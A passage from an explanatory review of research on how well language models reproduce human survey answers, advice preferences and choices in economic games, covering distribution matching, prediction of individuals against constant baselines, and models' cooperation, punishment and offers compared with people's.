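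Some misalignment is unavoidable with so few annotators. If a large population were split exactly 50–50, the percentage among ten people would be off by about 12 points on average, and only a quarter of such groups would split five to five. The model's 20 answers add more noise, so a model as divided as the population would still have an average misalignment of about 15 points on such a question. Many of the models had more than three times that. Chance cannot explain their confidence either, since a model equally likely to give either answer would show an average confidence of about 59% over 20 answers.

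The wording of the prompt matters more. Models had to reply in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one of the two actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues added this rule because most models otherwise often said that both options were possible. The annotators, by contrast, could answer that the actions were "about the same", and did so 7% of the time. The 90% figure therefore describes how consistently a model chooses when it has to, not how certain it would sound in an ordinary conversation.

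When at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, the researchers checked whether the model leaned the same way. Leading models almost always did when the annotators were unanimous, but went against the majority in 15% to 20% of scenarios when agreement was between 80% and 90%. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse, and some were barely better than chance.

Models sometimes disagreed with a clear majority of annotators. One user manages a team that is panicking about layoffs, and the user is just as frightened. Nine in ten annotators advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Another user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

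A majority of eight out of ten people can arise by chance. If the population were evenly split on a question, a sample of ten would produce a majority at least that large about 11% of the time. But if all levels of agreement in the population were equally common, the majority in the population would be on the other side in only about 3% of questions with an eight-to-two vote. Most of the 15% to 20% is therefore probably real disagreement between the models and people.

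### Asking for a distribution directly

A researcher can ask the model to estimate the distribution of people's answers instead of repeatedly sampling single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two approaches using the American General Social Survey from 2016 to 2024 (ten questions on subjects such as trust, happiness and abortion) and the World Values Survey (16 questions, with respondents in 63 countries).

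They gave four models the demographic details of about 100 respondents per question. One prompt asked for the single answer that this person would give. The other asked for the probability that the person would choose each option. Chen and colleagues then combined the results across respondents and compared them with the human distribution. These are the Jensen-Shannon divergences, where lower is better:

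| Model | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Asking for probabilities instead of single answers brought every model's results closer to people's in both surveys, probably because a single answer discards the model's estimates for the other options. If a model estimates that each person in a group has a 60% chance of saying yes, its best single answer is yes for every person, and the combined result is 100% yes instead of 60%.

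Chen and colleagues describe the best results as essentially the human distribution, which slightly overstates the match. On a question that splits people evenly between two answers, a model that predicts 62% to 38% has a divergence of 0.011, and one that predicts about 83% to 17% has a divergence of 0.090. The improvement is large, but a 12-point error could still matter when forecasting a close vote.

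The probability prompt also failed more often. Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable output 57% of the time on the American survey and 85% of the time on the world survey, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 40% of the time on the world survey. The scores for these two models cover only their usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had no such failures. A model that matches the overall distribution well may still predict individuals poorly, and none of the four models predicted people's answers better than a simple lookup table based on demographics.

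Like the estimates in the dictator-game benchmark, these probabilities are forecasts about people. They are useful for replacing human participants, but they do not measure the model's own social preferences. The same issue arises with decision models, because their output can be used either as a forecast or as probabilities for sampling choices in a simulation.

### Should an adviser reproduce disagreement?

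A model used to simulate a population should make choices as varied as people's. In a University of Michigan article on the Turing test, Wadley lists product design, policymaking and education as areas where ChatGPT's narrow range of preferences limits its use. It is less clear that a model giving advice should vary in the same way.

In a summary of their study, Taubenfeld and colleagues appeal to "distributional pluralism", the principle that a model's responses should reflect the variety of human views instead of converging on one. The principle is somewhat persuasive because one model can nudge millions of users in the same direction.

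But matching the distribution would be an odd way to advise anyone. Suppose 60% of people think the user should ask the sister for the $500 and 40% would give her more time. A model with zero misalignment would tell 60% of users to ask and 40% to wait, even if their situations were identical. A user who asked the model twice might get opposite answers. Each answer would still be one-sided, so no user would learn that people disagree.

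An adviser can express the disagreement within a single answer by saying that people are divided, explaining what each side cares about and asking how badly the user needs the money. Some annotators may disagree because they imagined different sisters or different budgets, and asking the user would settle that better than a random draw. Taubenfeld and colleagues agree that a model should ideally acknowledge the merits of the other option, but their measure records only which action it recommends. A model that explained both sides well but always recommended the same action would get the same score as one that recommended that action without ever mentioning the alternative.

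Disagreement with a clear majority is a stronger reason for concern, because a model that advises against what nine in ten people would recommend neither matches the distribution nor follows the majority. But the annotators' choices are opinions about good advice, and nobody tested whether hiding fear from a worried team works better than admitting it.

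## Predicting particular people

A model can match a distribution and still be wrong about individuals. Suppose three people play three games, and the model predicts the percentage of their money that each will give, send or contribute. In each cell, the first number is the person's choice and the second is the model's prediction.

| | Dictator game | Trust game (trustor) | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
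| Ana | 0 / 60 | 80 / 80 | 40 / 10 |
| Ben | 30 / 30 | 20 / 50 | 10 / 40 |
| Carla | 60 / 0 | 50 / 20 | 70 / 70 |
| Average | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |

The model's predictions for each game are the three human choices in a different order, so its averages are exactly right and the earth mover's distance is zero in every game. Yet it predicts that Ana, who gives nothing in the dictator game, will give 60%, and that Carla, who gives 60%, will give nothing. Shuffling a game's predictions among the players never changes their average or spread, so matching both is no evidence that the model can predict what Ana will do.

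Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using models as stand-ins for people. Of these, 35 compared only averages or other group-level results, and 11 compared distributions. The other six compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions, but none checked whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for every person.

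### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues split each answer in three steps:

1. Answer = item mean + personal deviation
2. Personal deviation = stable signal + noise
3. Stable signal = general part + item-specific part

The item mean in the dictator game is 30, so Ana's deviation is −30 and Carla's is +30. The stable signal is the part of a deviation that would recur if the same person played again. Noise is the part that would change, perhaps because Ana was in a hurry the first time.

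The general part is a person's average stable deviation across all the items, and the item-specific part is the rest. If the choices in the table contain no noise, Carla's stable deviations are +30, 0 and +30. Her general part is +20, and her item-specific parts are +10, −20 and +10. Ana's deviations are −30, +30 and 0, so her general part is zero. She is no more or less generous than the others overall, but she will trust a stranger with money that she would not give away.

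To score a model on the deviations alone, Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculate

de-meaned R² = [corr(zₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ, ẑₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ)]²

where zₚᵢ is person p's answer to item i, ẑₚᵢ is the model's prediction of it and z̄ᵢ is the human item mean. The correlation runs over every pair of person and item. Subtracting the item mean removes the credit a model would otherwise get for knowing which items receive high answers. In the table, the products of the real and predicted deviations add up to −1,800 in the dictator game and +900 in each of the others, so the de-meaned R² is exactly zero.

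Like any correlation, the measure ignores size, so a model that made every deviation ten times too small would still score 100%.

### The noise ceiling

No model can predict the noise in people's answers, so even an ideal one would score below 100%. To estimate the highest possible score, researchers need the same people to answer the same items twice. Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people who each answered more than 500 questions, includes such repeats, a median of about four weeks apart.

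Suppose a person's deviations on the two occasions are s + n₁ and s + n₂, where s is the stable signal and the noise is unrelated from one occasion to the next. The two deviations then have only s in common, and their correlation is

var(s) ÷ [var(s) + var(n)].

This correlation is the stable signal's share of the variance. It is also the noise ceiling, the score that a perfect predictor of s would get. Across the 49 items Ahn and colleagues analysed, the correlation was 0.612, so the ceiling is 61.2% and the other 38.8% of the variance is noise.

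A person's earlier answer contains noise too, so using it to predict their later answer would give a de-meaned R² of 0.612², or about 37%, well below the ceiling of 61.2%. That 37% may be a fairer target for a model. The ceiling could also be somewhat too high if people remember their first answers and repeat them.

### Four datasets and a constant prediction

Ahn and colleagues scored predictions for four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, the model received a persona prompt built from a person's other survey answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the Megastudy, which used similar personas to predict how people from the same pool would answer in new studies. ANES is an American election survey from 2016, and SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The SocSci210 predictions come from Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on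 170 of the experiments, and the results here cover the other 40.

| Dataset | Model | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting the item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100. Each dataset has its own scoring rule, so they are comparable only within a row.

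GPT-4.1 predicted fairly well which Megastudy items would get high answers. Its average predictions for 133 items had a correlation of 0.774 with the human item means. But its predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations from those means. The figure for ANES is higher mostly because of two of its four items, party identification and political ideology, which can probably be predicted from a person's other political answers. For patriotism, the figure was 0.05%.

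In all four datasets, the model was less accurate than a constant prediction, which gave everyone the average of other participants' answers to the item. A constant prediction does well because it is rarely far wrong. In the table of three players, predicting each game's average for everyone gives an average error of 20 points, compared with about 27 for the shuffled predictions.

The comparison slightly favors the constant, which requires human answers to the same question. A model that loses to the constant may therefore still be useful, but a high accuracy score is not evidence that it can tell people apart. Twin-2K-500, for example, judged its simulated people by comparing the model's accuracy with people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test, the model reached 89.0% of people's own accuracy, while the constant reached 92.6%.

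Correlating predictions with answers across questions for each person also gives a model credit for knowing the item means. Peng and colleagues instead correlated across people for each outcome, and the average was only about 0.2. They warn that a much higher figure from another study came from correlating across questions. In the Megastudy, the constant prediction had an average correlation across questions of 0.415 with a person's answers, compared with 0.350 for GPT-4.1.

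Ahn and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1's slight ability to predict individual differences was real. They shuffled its predictions among the participants in each Megastudy study, as in the table of three players, and repeated the shuffle 10,000 times. The de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to an average of 0.002%, and no shuffle scored above 0.036%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have drawn some information from each persona that was specific to that person.

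### Which part of a person the models miss

In Twin-2K-500, the stable signal is 61.2 percentage points, of which 54.8 are item-specific and 6.4 are general. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general part but only a tenth of the item-specific part. People's earlier answers to the same items recovered 88% of the general part and 58% of the item-specific part, so unpredictable human answers don't fully explain the models' poor scores.

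The general part may be small because the items have little in common. Someone who gives higher answers than others on a mixture of unrelated questions may just tend to choose high numbers. When Ahn and colleagues looked only at ten questions about support for government policies, the general part rose from 6.4% to 18.9% of the variance. A set of games that all involved generosity might also have a larger general part.

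The model recovered item-specific signal accounting for 13.4% of the variance on those ten policy questions, compared with 0.4% on 29 items outside the policy task, although people's item-specific signal was of similar size in both sets. A persona that covers someone's politics helps predict their view of a policy, but is much less helpful for predicting how they will respond to an unrelated experiment.

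### Richer personas and further training

More detailed personas improved predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² at temperature 0 was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with the full record of a person's earlier answers. Newer models did about as well as GPT-4.1. With full personas, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default temperature.

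The survey records behind the personas contained more information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, to these records. It scored 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. However, the regression had an advantage because it had learned from other participants' answers to the same items.

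Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, had a stranger effect. Two of the datasets include a model fine-tuned on participants' survey answers, along with the model it started from:

| Before → after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1, Megastudy | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions ÷ spread of human answers | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Item-specific signal recovered, as % of variance | 4.3 → 1.7 | 5.7 → 0.5 |
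| Correlation of item means with people's | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |

The fine-tuned models' answers varied more, as human answers do, but the added variation mostly didn't match how the people actually differed. Adding random numbers to the original predictions would also have widened their spread and made them worse predictions of individuals' answers. A researcher who checked only the ratio of standard deviations would have counted both fine-tuned models as improvements. Some of the decline may be specific to these training runs, because Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model was also worse at following instructions.

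Fine-tuning on experiments seems to have improved Socrates's predictions of people mainly within those experiments. One version had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the 170 studies used in its training and 0.73% on the other 40. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% on the first group and 1.77% on the second.

### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can imitate individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering their life story and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, the questionnaire and the games. A language model received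 each person's interview transcript and predicted that person's answers.

The original version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is not the share of survey answers that the model got right. It is the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, after removing survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. The last column of this table divides each accuracy by people's own 79.5%:

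| Prediction of survey answers | Accuracy | Share of people's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The ratio makes every method look good, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives a ratio of 75%. A better measure is how much of the 20.2-percentage-point gap between the accuracy of that simple method and people's own consistency a method closes. Predictions based on the interview closed half of the gap, and predictions based on the interview and other survey answers closed two-thirds.

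This is still a much better result than that of Ahn and colleagues, whose models all did worse than a constant prediction. Newer technology can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o with the interviews also did better than predicting the most common answer, scoring 65.6% on the same questions. The match between the persona and the questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues found that the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The General Social Survey covers family, religion, work and politics, which people also talk about when they tell their life story.

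Park and colleagues also checked whether the model was responding to the person at all by comparing its answers with those it gave when it had no information about anyone. When given demographic details, the model matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. When given the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time.

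For economic games, however, Park and colleagues' results look much like those of Ahn and colleagues. The following correlations are across people within each game, so they measure whether the model can tell who gives more:

| Game | Demographic details | Interview | Person's own choice two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
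| Trust game, share returned | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Public goods game | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The average retest correlation in these games is 0.44, so, as before, the noise ceiling is about 44% of the variance. The model's correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1%. People are less consistent in these games than in the survey, but that explains only a small part of the model's failure.

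Other measures of the same predictions hide this. When Park and colleagues correlated each person's five choices with the model's five predictions, the average correlation was 0.48 with the interview and 0.56 with demographic details alone. These correlations put the two prompts in the opposite order, and they look respectable largely because the model can predict which games attract larger amounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error with the interview was 0.28, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

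Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals the values people express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They propose asking people to make hypothetical choices about dividing money, which are much closer to the games than interview questions are. This would fit the pattern in Twin-2K-500, where the model did best on questions its personas covered.

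The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. A long interview helps a model predict a person's answers on the subjects the interview covers, but dividing the model's accuracy by the person's retest accuracy exaggerates the benefit. Neither study offers good evidence that a model can predict how generous or trusting a particular person will be in a game.

### When individual match is irrelevant

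Many uses of a model don't require it to predict individuals accurately. A charity that wants to forecast its average donation needs accurate item means, and one that wants to know how many people will give nothing needs an accurate distribution. The shuffled model at the start of this section would meet both needs perfectly. Individual match is also meaningless in a study of a model's own social preferences, because the model isn't meant to predict any particular person's choice.

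The best source for a distribution can predict individuals poorly. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 shared questions. On average, about 7% of the public survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' distribution, compared with about 11% of their best simulation's answers. But predicting that every participant would give the public survey's most common answer was right only 56.3% of the time, while the simulation was right 71.8% of the time. The public survey is still the better source for what Americans in general think, if it included the question.

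Individual match matters when a decision depends on who the person is, as when filling in answers that someone skipped, choosing which customers to contact or letting a software agent negotiate as its user would. A study of whether generous people are also trusting needs simulated people who combine answers as real people do, but they need not correspond to anyone in particular. Shuffling complete sets of answers among people would not affect such a study, but shuffling each game separately would distort the correlations it measures. In the table of three players, people who give more in the dictator game tend to contribute more to the public good (r = 0.5), but the model's predictions for the two games are negatively correlated (r = −1).

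Better prediction of individuals doesn't guarantee accurate results for a group either. Park and colleagues had participants and simulations take part in five psychology experiments. Even when the simulations used interviews and survey answers, the median simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the human one. Each effect is the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so it looks larger when simulated people vary too little. This lack of variation accounted for a little over a third of the exaggeration, and larger differences between conditions accounted for the rest. In one experiment, on how people assign blame for harm, a researcher who relied on the simulated effect would recruit 25 people per condition instead of the 94 needed to detect the human effect.

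## Equal averages from different decision rules

A model can match the average and the distribution of people's choices while following rules that people do not follow. The difference appears when conditions change. Suppose three populations play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with partners who cooperate at random half the time. The coin-flippers do the same. Half of the constant players always cooperate and the other half always defect. The copiers repeat whatever their partner did in the previous round.

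| | Coin-flippers | Constant players | Copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same choice in two successive rounds | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Cooperation after cooperation minus cooperation after defection | 0 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Cooperation when every partner defects | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In any single round, half of each population cooperates, so neither the average nor the distribution of choices can distinguish the populations. A researcher can identify the constant players by checking whether each player repeats the same choice, which requires at least two choices per player. To identify the copiers, the researcher has to compare how often players cooperate after their partner cooperated and after their partner defected. The difference between the two rates measures conditional cooperation, meaning cooperation that depends on what the partner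 does.

When every partner defects, none of the copiers cooperates after the first round, while the coin-flippers and constant players still average 50% cooperation. A forecast based only on the overall rate would be 50 percentage points too high for the copiers.

The conditional gap can mislead if partners react to the player. Suppose the constant players meet partners who copy their previous move. After the first round, the constant cooperators see only cooperation and the constant defectors see only defection. Pooling the two groups gives a gap of 100 points, although no player is responding to its partner. Calculating the gap separately for each player, or using partners with a fixed script, avoids this mistake.

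### Partners who stay and partners who change

People usually cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In a 2022 experiment, human participants cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, and 28.5% when the partner kept changing. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small open-weight models a game with the same payoffs. Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE did the opposite, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Its average over the two conditions was 39%, compared with 42% for people, so a study that pooled the conditions would have found a close match.

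Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma 7B and Falcon 7B cooperated in more than 87% of rounds in each. These results are weak evidence about each model because each figure appears to come from a single game of 100 rounds. The "changing partners" were also a single opponent without a memory.

People can also reach a cooperation rate near 50% through a mixture of rules. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Without chat between the players, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. From a list of possible strategies, the researchers estimated the mixture that made the observed choices most likely. It was mainly constant defection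 and "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then never cooperating again.

In other sessions, where players could chat before every round, people cooperated 85% of the time with GPT-5.2 and about 8 percentage points less with another person. The estimated strategies differed more than the cooperation rates. Against a person, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy, with a share of 40%. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Against GPT-5.2, the share of tit-for-tat was zero, and the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, whose share was 40%, up from 15% against a person.

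Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same choices as long as the partner keeps cooperating, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos therefore caution that their estimates don't clearly distinguish the two strategies. GPT-5.2's own choices fitted tit-for-tat best, but once a person had defected, it punished for longer than people do, a difference that a test without defections could not have detected.

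### Cooperation through reward or punishment

A group can also reach human levels of cooperation by unusual means. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy joined one of two groups. Only members of the sanctioning group could reward or punish one another.

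Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Spending one token on a reward gave another member one token, and spending one on punishment took three away. In a sanctioning group with N members, a player who contributed c earned

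Each player's payoff is (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions ÷ N) + 20 − tokens spent on rewards and punishments + rewards received − 3 × punishments received, where c is the player's own contribution and N is the number of players.

Each player earns 52 tokens if all contribute fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt included the rules, the player's own last five rounds and anonymous data on everyone's choices, but did not state a goal. The runs took place between January and March 2025.

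| | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
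| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost exactly as much as people and nearly always joined the sanctioning group. The human figure for joining covers only the final rounds, because people moved into that group over time. But people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and no model punished more often than it rewarded.

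The ratio doesn't measure how much punishment there was. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the target. With average contributions of 18.71 and no punishment, Llama's players would have earned about 51.2 tokens per round. They earned 46.8, which implies roughly one punishment per player per round, alongside a very large number of rewards. GPT-4o contributed five tokens less but earned more (48.1) because it never punished.

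Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence, but the models may instead have had few free-riders to punish. The four models at the top of the table without reasoning training had none. o1-preview chose the group without sanctions 52.4% of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer 51.4% of the time. For o3-mini at high effort, both figures were 29.5%. Most free-riders were therefore probably in the group where nobody could punish them. Putting a scripted free-rider into the sanctioning group would show whether the models are unwilling to punish or just rarely have a reason to.

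The averages also don't show how contributions changed over time. The four non-reasoning models reached high contributions and kept them up. Contributions by o1-mini declined towards zero, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort alternated between cooperating and free-riding. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stayed at a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens. At low effort, it had nearly the same average as o1-preview (9.28 and 9.24) but never contributed 15 tokens or more, whereas o1-preview did so in 44% of rounds and contributed almost nothing in most of the others.

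The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. Arguments about cooperation were 63 points more common in the increasingly cooperative models' answers than in o1-mini's, which more often mentioned equilibrium play or the benefits of free-riding. In one answer, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". These stated reasons are consistent with the models' choices but may not be what produced them.

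The contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely held when the game had different parameters or was told as a story. It is less certain that reasoning training causes free-riding, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each, compared with five for the others.

### Punishment without much regard to cost

*Outraged AI* tested punishment by an observer who had nothing to gain from it. One player had divided 30 points with another in one of six ways, from 15:15 to 20:10 in one-point steps. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero at a cost of 0 to 9 points. Each observer made 60 decisions, one for each combination of division and cost. The human sample was 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. In June and July 2025, each of four models made the same 60 decisions 1,017 times, each time with a persona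 prompt based on a different participant.

All four models punished more often than people. The table compares the odds ratios printed in the paper with those that its regression coefficients imply:

| Model | Coefficient | Odds ratio implied by coefficient | Odds ratio in paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.55 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
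| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.33 | about 91 million | 8.4 |

The small discrepancy for DeepSeek-R1 is due to rounding, but the mismatch for DeepSeek-V3 changes the ranking. The printed value of 8.4 would make DeepSeek-V3 the closest of the four models to people, but its coefficient, which separation probably inflated, makes it the furthest from them.

The models' responses to unfairness and cost are more informative than their overall punishment rates. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, as if they were applying a rule to punish any unfairness. People also punished less as the cost rose. An increase of one standard deviation in cost, about 2.9 points, multiplied their odds of punishing by 0.45. The models generally responded less to cost, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more when punishment cost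 more. Real money can't easily explain why people cared more about cost, because each point was worth only 0.01 yuan.

The models' decisions were also easier to predict. A machine-learning program predicted 77% of people's decisions and between 88% and 99% of the models' from the unfairness of the division, the cost of punishing and the observer's reported emotions. A study with only very unfair divisions and cheap punishment would probably have found a smaller difference between models and people, because both would have had strong reasons to punish.

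Some of the models' severity may come from the study asking observers to rate how they felt about the division before deciding. A follow-up experiment found that this question made people punish more, and that it had an even larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and both DeepSeek models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the extra effect had a coefficient of 4.46, which is larger than the 3.55 gap between its punishment and people's in the main study. The two regressions used different human samples, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but without the question that gap might have been much smaller or absent.

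The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two models and closer to people overall. But in the public goods game, reasoning models were further from people than Llama 3.3 70B was. Reasoning training may therefore make models more human-like in some games but not in others.

### Higher stakes and different partners

The ultimatum game is another test, because a researcher can change the amount of money or the other player without changing the rules. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 with a responder who was either a human or an AI. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a person in the other half. The table gives each model's average offer and how many percentage points the offer changed with each condition. Changes of less than two points could be due to chance.

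| Model | Average offer | Stake ten times larger | Human responder instead of AI | Advising instead of playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −4.8 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.1 | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −1.8 | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | +0.9 |

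Llama 3.3 70B's average offer is closest to the human average of just over 40%, but only because it combines two extremes. The model offered close to the whole sum when it played for itself against another AI, and about 72 points less when it advised a person. Facing a human responder had a small effect on average because it lowered the offer by about 22 points when the model played for itself and raised it by about 15 points when the model gave advice.

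The reasons that models gave also don't always justify their offers. Many answers described generosity as protection against rejection. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would accept. But Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly everything, even though its average answer was only 10% when Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share a responder should accept. Its offers were far larger than a responder with that minimum would require.

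Araujo and Uhlig did not test people. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models with 458 human proposers from an experiment in villages in Northeast India. The stakes in that experiment ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the largest was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The models received almost the same instructions as the human proposers, 150 times in each condition, and were also tested with a stake of 200,000 rupees.

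The human proposers offered only 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%. They had read in their instructions that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. A model that offered 40% under the same instructions would be twice as generous as people.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20% on average, almost exactly the human figure, but it responded differently to changes in the stakes. People offered a smaller share of the money as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 4.1's percentage offers also trended downward, but more weakly and with ups and downs along the way. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose percentage offers fell each time the stakes rose, but it offered just 2% on average.

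The researchers also ran a dictator game to check whether the models were taking possible rejection into account. A proposer who fears rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, where the other player has no veto. Five of the ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, generally offered more in the ultimatum game. GPT-4's average ultimatum offer of 23% was fairly close to what people offer, but it gave more in the dictator game, which fear of rejection can't explain.

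An irrelevant detail, money held before the game, affected models' offers more than people's. Some prompts stated that the model had 493 rupees before the game, about as much as some human participants had earned in an earlier task. Earlier earnings did not significantly change people's offers, but the 493 rupees lowered the offers of most models, substantially for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

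### Fixed levels of reasoning

People also change their behaviour during a game as they learn what others do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models instead choose a level of strategic reasoning at the start and keep to it. The idea of levels comes from the beauty contest, a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2. Higher levels pick numbers closer to zero, which is the equilibrium.

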